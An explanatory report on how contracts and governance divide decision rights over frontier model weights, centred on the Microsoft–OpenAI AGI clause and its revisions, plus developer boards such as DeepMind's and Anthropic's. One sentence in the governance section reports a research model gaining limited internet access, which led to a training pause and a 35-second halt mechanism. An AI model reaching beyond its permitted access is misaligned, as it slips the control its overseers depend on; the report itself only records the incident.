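# Who decides what happens to frontier model weights after a capability milestone

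## What it means to hold rights over a model's weights

A trained AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, cost so much to build that developers turn to investors and cloud companies for money and machines, and in return give up by contract some of the choices about the weights. A decision right is the authority to make one such choice, such as whether to run, copy, share, sell or delete the weights. Some contracts and company policies shift decision rights at a capability milestone, a stated level of ability at which rights or duties change. The main example is a clause in the agreement between OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI since 2019. The clause would have ended Microsoft's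 rights to new models once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence.

### Costly to make, cheap to copy, hard to recall

The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes weights as "the billions or trillions of numbers that determine an AI model's outputs". A training program sets these numbers by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring the error in its predictions and adjusting the numbers slightly. FTC staff estimate that Meta trained its Llama 3 model on text equal in length to about 112 million novels. In April 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the Claude developer Anthropic, put the cost of the models then in training at close to $1 billion and expected it to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

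Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing compared with training them. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they run, points out that a competitor with a stolen copy can use it, adapt it or sell access to it at negligible extra cost. Ordinary business also creates more places where a copy can leak, because a company that serves millions of requests keeps the same unchanged file on rented chips and in shared data centres.

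Getting a copy back is harder still. In 2023 Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted unofficial copies of its first Llama model. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025), it gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests. A lender can repossess an aircraft because there is only one of it, but a borrower who returns a hard drive of weights may have kept copies.

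### The separate rights

A contract can divide at least nine rights over a model's weights among different parties. These rights rest mostly on contract law and partly on trade secret law, which protects valuable information that its holder keeps secret.

| Right | What the holder may do | Needs a copy? | Main legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Send inputs to the model and use its answers | No | Contract |
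| Host | Keep the weights on its own machines and operate them there | Yes | Contract, plus trade secret law while the weights stay secret |
| Fine-tune | Train the weights further on new data, which produces a changed model | Yes, unless the developer offers tuning as a service | As for hosting |
| Train on outputs | Use the model's answers to teach another model, a practice known as distillation | No | Contract |
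| Sell access | Charge customers for the model's answers | Not always; a reseller can pass requests on | Contract |
| Sublicense | Pass some of its own rights to a third party | Only to hand one over | Contract, normally with express permission |
| Publish | Let anyone download the weights | Yes | The developer's own choice; a secrecy promise usually bars a licensee |
| Withhold | Keep a finished model from the public or from a partner | Works only while others lack a usable copy | Possession and secrecy |
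| Delete | Destroy its own copy or require others to destroy theirs | Reaches only the copies it knows about | Control of the machine, or another party's promise |

Companies combine these rights in ways that the word "owning" does not fully describe. Under Meta's Llama 3 licence, Meta keeps ownership of the original materials, while users own the modified versions they make. Many developers forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, but FTC staff found that at least one cloud company that had invested in a developer had access to the outputs of that developer's models and planned to train its own models on them.

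### What the law protects

Trade secret law is the natural protection for a developer that keeps its weights private. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers information that has economic value because others do not know it, if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer can sue a thief, or a partner who breaks a duty of confidence. But publication ends this protection, and the statute allows rivals to reverse-engineer. The Leaflet's *The heart of AI is not the code, it is the weights* recounts that reverse engineering used to mean taking a program apart. With a model, outsiders can observe its behavior through its public interface, so a rival may learn much of what the weights can do without obtaining the file.

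Two companies can agree by contract to divide the rights over a model's weights in almost any way, but the contract binds only them. A stranger who finds leaked weights on a website is not bound by it.

Copyright, unlike a contract, binds everyone. If weights were copyrightable, their owner could sue anyone who copied them without permission, and a licensee who broke a condition on the permission to copy would be liable for infringement as well as breach of contract. Henderson and Lemley think weights probably aren't copyrightable, for two reasons. First, American copyright requires a human author with creative control over the work, and although a developer picks the data and the training method, an automated process sets each weight. Second, copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, which is roughly what weights are.

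The best counter-argument compares weights to object code, the ones and zeros of a compiled program. No human can easily read object code either, yet courts have protected it since the early 1980s, and someone who downloads weights copies the whole file, as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, and that weights have no such original. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. The developer rarely owns that data, and the claim would help the writers who are suing AI companies for copying their books and articles. The US Copyright Office has already given those writers some support by taking the position that anything contained in the weights is a fixed copy, though *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) objects that no case backs that position.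 Outsiders may therefore have a better copyright claim to fragments of a model than its developer has to the whole.

Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide for lawyers, also rates copyright in weights as unlikely and says bare numerical values are unlikely to qualify for a patent. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that there is still no settled precedent. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* proposes another route to protection, the European Union's special right in databases, which has no American equivalent.

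The uncertainty matters most for models that anyone can download. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, even where misuse was clear. They also warn that federal copyright law may override contract claims that try to recreate copyright. A negotiated deal between two large companies is probably easier to enforce, since both sides clearly agreed to it and its main duties, such as payment, delivery and secrecy, do not depend on copyright.

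In the United States, publishing weights also raises a free-speech question. Federal appeals courts treated human-readable source code as protected speech in encryption cases around 2000. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likens weights to object code instead, because they instruct a machine and communicate little to a person. One of those courts, the Ninth Circuit, declined to extend protection to object code. If judges accept the comparison, a government will find it easier to restrict the release of weights than the release of source code. That precedent is weak, however, because the Ninth Circuit later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case.

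### Owners, licensees, users and shareholders

The owner of a model holds whatever legal rights exist in the weights, except those it has granted to others. A licensee has permission to do particular things with the weights and may or may not receive a copy. Someone who uses the model through an interface sends requests to the developer's or a cloud company's machines and never receives the weights, so the operator can cut off access by closing the user's account. In January 2024, OpenAI closed the account of a developer who had used its model to imitate a US presidential candidate.

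A shareholder owns part of the company, not part of the weights. Shares carry a claim on profits and sometimes voting rights. A director votes on the company's decisions, which may include whether to release a model. A board observer attends meetings but has no vote.

Anthropic shows how far these positions can diverge. Amazon and Google are expected to hold more than a quarter of its stock between them after the November 2026 share offering, according to preliminary figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Both hold Class N stock, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). That class has no votes except where the law requires them. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake elects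 a majority of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders casts 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Amazon and Google therefore ordinarily cannot use their shares to elect a director or to stop or force the release of a model.

A two-person start-up can download one of the Qwen models that the Chinese company Alibaba has released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It then holds a complete copy of that model, which it may run, alter, sell access to and republish as long as it keeps to the licence. It owns no part of Alibaba and has no say over the next model.

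Amazon and Google may have obtained influence by contract. The public cannot fully check, because Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed with its prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

### What investors have obtained

The fullest official account of such contracts is the FTC staff report. In January 2024 the agency ordered companies to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By the time the report appeared in January 2025, publicly reported investments had reached $13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. The evidence from the companies runs to September 2024. Staff anonymised or redacted much of it, so many findings concern "at least one" unnamed partnership. The commissioners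 did not endorse the staff's conclusions.

The investors received more than equity and a share of revenue. At least one partnership allowed the cloud company's executives to advise the developer, and at least one gave the investor advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. Several agreements limited the developer's freedom to offer the same benefits to rival cloud companies.

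Other terms concern the weights more directly. Multiple partnerships gave the investor access to some of the developer's core technology, which staff define to include models, training methods and source code. In certain cases the investor could also test or commercialise it. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until it could build competitive models of its own. Engineers from one partner could work inside the other, and one company described them as the main way of sharing technical knowledge. Those engineers would keep what they had learned even if a company had to delete the weights.

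Among the terms that staff could publish, a parity clause comes closest to giving the investor a say over release. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not launch a new model through its own interface before launching it on the investor's cloud. The clause did not let the investor order or forbid a release, but the developer would have breached it by first trying out a powerful model with only its own customers.

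The report's influence has been limited. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's review, called its significance uncertain under the Trump administration. In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fell outside its merger rules because it found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. The companies' roles still overlap. Anthropic's 2026 filing, as quoted by EconoTimes, describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

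### Residual control and power in practice

No contract can list every question that will arise about a model nobody has built yet. In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart called the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open "residual control", and treated it as the substance of ownership. Suppose a cloud company may host a model for business customers for five years, and the contract doesn't say whether it may fine-tune the model for an army. The cloud company needs the developer's permission if the developer has residual control, but can go ahead over the developer's objections if it has that control itself. Residual control is especially important for capability milestones, because the parties must describe in advance a level of ability that neither has seen. If their definition turns out to be vague, the outcome may depend on who holds residual control.

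Grossman and Hart had in mind assets like factories, where the owner can keep others out. But two parties can each have a working copy of a model's weights. The developer may then hold the contractual right to decide how the weights are used, while the partner can act first and leave the developer to discover the breach, prove it and find a court that will act in time. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew a similar distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision.

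Real authority over a model takes more than possession of its weights. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella said that his company could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. FTC staff quote his reasons: besides the legal rights, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". The developers had also committed to spend a large portion of their investors' money on those investors' cloud services, so even an investor without a vote may run the machines the developer depends on.

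Formal power and actual control can differ inside a developer too. Anthropic's trust elects most of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### Developer, investor or state

Three parties have a serious claim to decide what happens to the weights after a capability milestone. The developer made the model, usually knows most about its dangers, and starts with the only copy. The investor paid for much of the work, may have built its own products on the model, and has a contract it can ask a court to enforce. The state is not normally a party to these agreements, but it is responsible for the safety of people outside them and can legislate without either company's consent.

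## The Microsoft–OpenAI agreement from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their first investment and licensing deal in July 2019 and had added to it or revised it at least four times by the end of April 2026. Under the 2019 deal, Microsoft's licence stopped at artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under the terms announced in April 2026, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and the companies mention no AGI condition on it. The 2019 contract became public through a lawsuit. Evidence for the later versions comes mainly from the companies' announcements, trial exhibits and press reports about documents the companies did not publish.

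### 2019: a licence for technology short of AGI

The idea that a board should have the last word on dangerous AI predates the Microsoft partnership. In November 2015, while planning OpenAI with Elon Musk, Sam Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes his email among the exhibits from Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission. By August 2018 OpenAI was seeking outside money, and it warned investors in its term sheet that its mission "takes precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

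Microsoft invested $1 billion the following summer and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI*, OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed a lot of capital for computing power but did not want to become a product company. It would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. From the start, the licence therefore covered only some of OpenAI's technology and did not extend to AGI.

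The 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a news item from the trial. OpenAI's charter uses almost the same words but has the plural "highly autonomous systems". On a strict reading of the contract, a single system must meet the definition, so a collection of specialised programs that together outperformed people at most jobs might not count.

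OpenAI's board decided whether a system met the definition of AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which draws on reporting by The Information and The Wall Street Journal, describes a clause that let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access to its technology once the board found that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The article mentions no outside check on that finding. If Microsoft disagreed, it would presumably have had to negotiate or sue.

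Accounts of the clause differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), understood it to cancel all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" suggests that the licence excluded only the AGI system and its successors, and that Microsoft kept the older models. The difference would have mattered a great deal to Microsoft, which had products running on those older models. Under the terms in force by 2025, the rights ran until 2030 if AGI did not come first.

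### 2020: Microsoft gets a copy of GPT-3

In September 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the large language model that preceded ChatGPT. Musk wrote on social media that OpenAI was now "essentially captured by Microsoft". Altman replied to him privately in October, and the exchange later became a trial exhibit. "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products", he wrote, adding that OpenAI could still release its own work and would keep offering access to the model through its public interface. Altman's reason for the deal was that he saw no way to compete with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, without many billions of dollars.

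The exclusive licence let Microsoft run GPT-3 on its own machines and put it into products. Other companies could not get the same licence, but OpenAI could still sell access to the model. Nobody regarded GPT-3 as AGI, so the licence did not test the 2019 clause. The exhibit list contains no mention of a new milestone, an expiry date or a new limit on Microsoft's research.

The deal gave Microsoft a working copy of a leading OpenAI model from 2020, so ending Microsoft's permission to use the model would no longer remove it from Microsoft's computers. In May 2023, while his lawyer was arranging to inspect OpenAI's documents, Musk wrote in a text message that one of his concerns was that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

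### 2023: a second test, measured in profit

Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in 2023, and the two companies added a test called "sufficient AGI" to their agreement. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits OpenAI's investors were entitled to, even if it had not yet earned them. Microsoft had to approve the method for determining this, which gave it a say over a milestone that the board had previously judged alone.

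The test makes sense only given OpenAI's structure at the time. Investors in its for-profit arm could receive returns up to a cap, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled it. Altman told Musk in October 2022 that OpenAI had seen no other way to raise the capital it needed and still be able to "give the AGI to humanity". A system able to generate the full capped return would, in principle, let OpenAI pay off its investors and then put its public mission first.

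A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which California Insider reported from the trial, set a target of $92 billion for the company's capped return on a $13 billion investment. The target was to rise with inflation and, from 2025, by a further 20 percent a year until Microsoft had received it. Before inflation, it would be about $110 billion after one such increase, $132 billion after two and $191 billion after four. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pointed out in court that the figure would more than double in under four years. The Decoder's remark that the $92 billion had since grown implies that the sufficient-AGI test followed this target. If so, the amount required to meet the test rose every year that OpenAI failed to reach it.

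Press accounts disagree about whether the profit test added to the 2019 definition or replaced it. The Decoder describes an addition. An earlier report by The Information, which Willison quotes from a summary on the news site TechCrunch, said the companies would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. If the test was an addition, the board could still have declared AGI under the 2019 wording without asking Microsoft. If it was a replacement, the board could not have ended Microsoft's rights unless Microsoft had first agreed to the method of calculation.

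### What Microsoft could not build

The agreement also restricted Microsoft's own research. Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI unit, found that the company could not pursue AGI by itself. According to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), the contract also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train by limiting computing power, which developers measure by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The Wall Street Journal reported that the bar on AGI lasted until 2030, but public accounts do not establish which version of the agreement introduced it.

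Microsoft could still train smaller language models and build image and voice systems, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). It developed its Phi family of small models partly to cut the cost of relying on OpenAI. Suleyman's team also tried to reproduce what OpenAI had built, with little success. He reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI was not sharing what it owed under the contract, and Microsoft's engineers struggled to understand how OpenAI's models did "chain of thought" reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering. Having a copy of a model was evidently not enough for them to work out how to make the next one. The 2025 agreement treated a model and the methods behind it separately.

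The ban on research made the AGI clause much riskier for Microsoft. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI in 2024, Microsoft could have lost access to the new system while still being barred from building its own. A court might have interpreted the contract in Microsoft's favor, or an unpublished term might have released Microsoft from the ban, but no such release appears in the published accounts.

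OpenAI never used the clause. It came up for renegotiation in 2025 because OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm, partly to prepare for selling shares to the public, and needed Microsoft's approval. According to The Decoder, Microsoft wanted the clause removed and its rights extended past 2030, while OpenAI refused to drop the clause and wanted to pay Microsoft less than the existing 20 percent of its revenue. One compromise under discussion was to replace AGI in the clause with "artificial superintelligence", a higher threshold that would probably have been reached later.

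### October 2025: rights that continue after AGI

The companies reached an agreement on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) published their joint summary as *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, and Microsoft attached its copy of the post to a *Form 8-K* (2025) for the US securities regulator. Microsoft "furnished" the post instead of filing it, which carries lighter legal liability. The post is a page of bullet points about a definitive agreement that is certainly much longer.

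Microsoft supported the restructuring, which turned OpenAI's for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion. Shares in such a company do not normally cap what their holder can earn, so the cap on which the 2023 profit test was based may no longer have existed. The companies did not say whether they had kept the test.

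It was still up to OpenAI to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel now had to verify the declaration. This protected Microsoft from a declaration by OpenAI's board alone. The summary leaves out who chooses the panel, what standard it applies, how long it may take and whether either company can appeal. It also doesn't mention any power for Microsoft to start the process. If OpenAI declared nothing, the pre-AGI terms continued.

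Those terms favoured Microsoft. Until AGI, it kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), and its Azure cloud remained the only one offering OpenAI's models by API, the interface that lets outside software send requests to a model. The exception was US national security customers, whom OpenAI could now serve on any cloud. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Verification would have saved OpenAI a lot of money at Microsoft's expense, so Microsoft had an equally strong financial reason to want the panel to take longer.

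OpenAI could now also release models with open weights, which anyone can download, if the models met "requisite capability criteria". The companies did not publish the criteria. The phrase could mean an upper limit on capability, which would keep OpenAI from giving away its most valuable systems, or a minimum standard.

#### Weights were not research IP

Some press accounts of Microsoft's rights to the weights contradict the companies' own summary. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* says Microsoft holds rights to the weights, architecture, inference code and fine-tuning code only until the panel confirms AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first. The companies' summary applies that deadline to something other than these rights.

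The revised terms gave Microsoft rights to "models and products" through 2032, now including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The earlier deadline, verified AGI or the end of 2030, applied to research IP, defined as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems. Research IP did not include a model's architecture (its design), its weights, the code for running and fine-tuning it, or IP in data-centre hardware and software. Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights".

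The article therefore applied the research deadline to items that the companies had excluded from it. For a model that OpenAI sold to customers, a finding of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and its access to OpenAI's methods, but not its rights to the weights. The summary sets no separate end date for the items on the list, so rights to a model's weights presumably last as long as rights to the model, through 2032.

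The companies did not define the phrase about safety guardrails or name anyone to decide what is appropriate. A later section considers whether anyone could enforce it.

#### A powerful model that OpenAI never released

One of the companies' examples of research IP, "models intended for internal deployment or research only", is not a method. It fits poorly with the exclusion of weights, because a model kept inside the company also consists of weights.

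The more natural way to reconcile the two is to treat internal models as research IP in their entirety and apply the exclusion to everything else. The list of exclusions opens with the words "Beyond that", which fits this reading. If the exclusion applied to internal models too, Microsoft would keep its rights to the weights of every OpenAI model through 2032, including those used only internally. But the example of internal models would then have hardly any effect, since little of a model remains without its weights, architecture and code. The full contract may well be clearer.

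If OpenAI had finished a very powerful model in early 2026, Microsoft would, on the more natural reading of the agreement, have had rights to it immediately, even if OpenAI used it only for its own research. This is because the agreement covered research IP. Those rights would last until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first, after which OpenAI could keep the model to itself.

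If OpenAI later sold the same model, it would presumably no longer count as internal, and Microsoft would have rights to it through 2032. OpenAI could also keep the large model in-house, use its answers to train a smaller one, and sell only the smaller one. Microsoft would then have long-term rights to the smaller model but no rights to the larger one after AGI.

Much would therefore have depended on how the word "intended" was interpreted. A company's intentions for a model can change several times during development, and the summary does not specify when to judge them. It also does not specify when OpenAI had to hand over an internal model, or whether "rights" here meant receiving a copy at all. Suleyman's earlier complaints suggest that the two companies could disagree about delivery even when the right was clear.

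#### Limits on using OpenAI's work to reach AGI

Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Nine days later, Suleyman announced a "superintelligence" team, but told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft would need several years to be fully on that path.

The one remaining restriction was that if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, the resulting models would be subject to compute thresholds. The companies gave no number, saying only that the thresholds were "significantly larger" than the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the day. The wording leaves it unclear whether they meant the total computation used to train a model or the size of the computer cluster that trains it. Either way, a fixed limit that looked generous in October 2025 would have become more restrictive as the industry built larger models.

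The restriction applied only to models that Microsoft trained using OpenAI's IP. Separating Microsoft's own work from that IP would have been difficult in practice, because its engineers had worked with OpenAI's technology for years.

The compute thresholds applied until somebody *declared* AGI, while Microsoft's research rights lasted until the panel *verified* it. Read literally, these terms let Microsoft use OpenAI's confidential methods with no limit on computing power between the declaration and the verification. The contract itself may close that gap.

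### February 2026: no change

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing. OpenAI and Microsoft issued a *Joint Statement* (OpenAI, 2026) the same day to reassure people that the October terms still held. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence across OpenAI's models and products. The contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved also stayed the same. The statement announced no new terms, so the October end dates and compute thresholds presumably remained in place.

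According to the statement, Azure remained the exclusive host of OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which treat each request separately and keep no memory of earlier ones. Azure would handle any such request to an OpenAI model, even if it came from a customer of a joint OpenAI–Amazon product. Microsoft would also receive its share of the revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. The companies said the definition of AGI was unchanged but did not quote it, so it is unclear from the statement whether the 2023 profit test was still part of it.

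### April 2026: which terms survived

The February arrangement lasted two months. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment dated 27 April. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may serve all its products on any cloud, though new products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Like the parity clause that Federal Trade Commission staff found in at least one AI partnership, this term governs the order in which clouds receive a product and does not let Microsoft block its launch.

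OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement gives no figure for the cap. PitchBook's analyst note *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts it at $38 billion and projects that OpenAI will reach it around 2028. Microsoft stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and found that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. They are right about money and exclusivity. Under the October terms, AGI would have ended both the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive rights. Since April, the payments no longer depend on AGI and Microsoft's rights are no longer exclusive, so OpenAI has lost its main financial reason for declaring AGI.

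The companies have not disclosed whether anything else still depends on AGI. The April announcement does not mention research IP, safety guardrails, the expert panel or the compute thresholds. Terms that an amendment leaves unchanged normally stay in force, which is a reason to think that these did. The companies also wrote that Microsoft will "continue" to have its licence to models and products, so the conditions on that licence, including the guardrails, may have continued too. But they described the amendment as a simplification, so they may have dropped the panel when they removed most of its work.

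Whether the research terms survived matters most. If they did, a finding by the panel would still end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's methods and, on the more natural reading, to models that OpenAI keeps in-house. The AGI clause would then remain in a reduced form that governs unreleased models. If the companies removed the research terms, they may have given Microsoft anything from no access to research to permanent access.

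Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, a Polish summary of Microsoft's annual report. OpenAI owed it another $6 billion. Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised to invest in OpenAI, and its stake was still 27 percent. These figures do not settle the question of research IP.

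OpenAI's own filing could reveal more. Fortune (2026) reported that the company filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026. The public cannot read that filing until OpenAI files openly. American rules then generally require a company to attach the contracts on which its business substantially depends, but it may black out sensitive parts, as Anthropic did with its commercial agreements.

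### One model, three dates

Suppose OpenAI trains a single model that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Its board promptly declares AGI and, where the agreement requires a panel, the panel agrees. The table shows who could then do what, depending on when this happened. OpenAI could run the model itself in every case.

| Right | Mid-2024 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
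| Run | OpenAI only | OpenAI; Microsoft too if OpenAI releases the model, through 2032 and with "guardrails" | OpenAI; Microsoft too if OpenAI releases the model, through 2032; guardrails unknown |
| Sell access | OpenAI only | OpenAI on any cloud; Microsoft too if OpenAI releases the model | The same, but OpenAI's choice of cloud no longer depends on AGI |
| Build on | OpenAI only; Microsoft reportedly may not build its own AGI | OpenAI; Microsoft too if OpenAI releases the model, with no compute threshold after the declaration | OpenAI; Microsoft probably too if OpenAI releases the model; any thresholds unknown |
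| Withhold from Microsoft | OpenAI | OpenAI, but probably only by keeping the model in-house | Unclear; depends on whether the research IP terms survived |

The mid-2024 column assumes that the board could still use the 2019 definition. If the profit test had replaced it, the board would have needed a method of calculation that Microsoft accepted. A model might be better than people at most work and still fail that test, for example because competition would keep its price low. Microsoft would then have kept its exclusive rights, and OpenAI could not have relied on the AGI clause to withhold the model. Even under the 2019 definition, OpenAI would have had difficulty withholding the model in practice, because Microsoft was its main supplier of computing power and the weights might already have been in Microsoft's data centres when the board made its finding.

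Under the terms in force in December 2025, the order of events matters more. Microsoft has research rights to a finished model while OpenAI keeps it in-house and has not declared AGI. The declaration lifts the compute thresholds, and the panel's verification ends the research rights, the exclusivity and the revenue share. If OpenAI then releases the model, Microsoft regains rights to it, but without exclusivity. An OpenAI board that wanted to keep the model from Microsoft would have to declare AGI, persuade the panel and then forgo selling the model. Without the declaration, Microsoft's rights to the unreleased model would last through 2030.

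As of June 2026, declaring AGI would change almost nothing about what happens to a model that OpenAI releases. Either way, Microsoft can use the model through 2032, OpenAI can sell it through Amazon or anyone else, and the revenue share continues up to its cap. A declaration might still make a difference only for a model that OpenAI keeps in-house, and the published terms do not show whether it would.

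## The case for the developer's own governing body

One option is to leave the decision to a small group inside the developer that is bound to a public purpose and has nothing to gain from a sale. In June 2015, six months before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman proposed to Elon Musk that a foundation should own whatever they built and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was unclear what that required, "the 5 of us would decide". He meant himself, Musk and the technology billionaires Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied "Agree on all". The Verge lists the exchange among the trial exhibits.

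Anthropic makes the same case for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who elect most of the company's board. When former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined the trust in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described it as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" and noted that its members own no shares in the company.

Part of the case is that a developer learns what a model can do before anyone else and can stop work on it at once, faster than any court or regulator could act. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's November 2026 paper *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

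The other part concerns motive. Investors want a return, and a model powerful enough to be dangerous is probably also worth a lot of money. OpenAI and Anthropic are now both public benefit corporations, so their directors can put safety ahead of revenue with less fear of investor lawsuits. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) describes this protection in Anthropic's case. The law does not ensure that directors will put safety first, so developers have tried to build a body that would.

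### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in January 2014, made the earliest known attempt. According to a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that would give an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind created. If the report is right, the agreement set a capability milestone five years before the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. It was also more ambitious, because it restricted the technology's owner and not just a licensee.

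The companies kept the text and the board's membership private. DeepMind's founders later sought a separate legal structure, closer to a nonprofit, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

It is unclear from public accounts whether the 2014 agreement is still in force. Even a well-drafted agreement would have been hard to enforce. Google owned DeepMind, paid its staff and supplied its computers, so DeepMind's managers would have had to sue their own employer.

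### OpenAI's founders and absolute control

OpenAI's founders wanted to avoid a future in which DeepMind controlled AGI alone. In October 2015 Altman suggested a Safety Board as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, like a system in which two people must turn keys together. He and Musk would be its first two members, and three others might join over the following year.

Within two years OpenAI's founders were arguing about who would control it. In September 2017 they were planning a for-profit company, and one proposed split gave Musk 51.2 percent of the shares and Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever 11 percent each. Sutskever proposed giving Musk three board seats and the other three founders one each. Musk wanted four, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", although he expected to lose it quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people.

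Brockman and Sutskever refused. They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that his conduct in the negotiation had made them doubt his assurances that he did not want it. According to notes by Musk's aide Shivon Zilis, their one non-negotiable demand was an ironclad agreement that no single person would ever have such control. Musk had withheld his usual quarterly donation of $5 million since August 2017. He left the board in February 2018 but kept making smaller payments until 2020.

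The term sheet that OpenAI sent to investors that August came close to the pure form of this view. It put the mission above profit and advised investors to treat an investment as something like a donation. The nonprofit's directors owed their legal duties "exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners", meaning the investors. A director who gave up billions of dollars to keep a dangerous model off the market would therefore have been doing the job as OpenAI had defined it.

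### The board that could not dismiss its chief executive

OpenAI's board used its authority on 17 November 2023 to dismiss Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes the reversal to an employee revolt and pressure from investors. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026).

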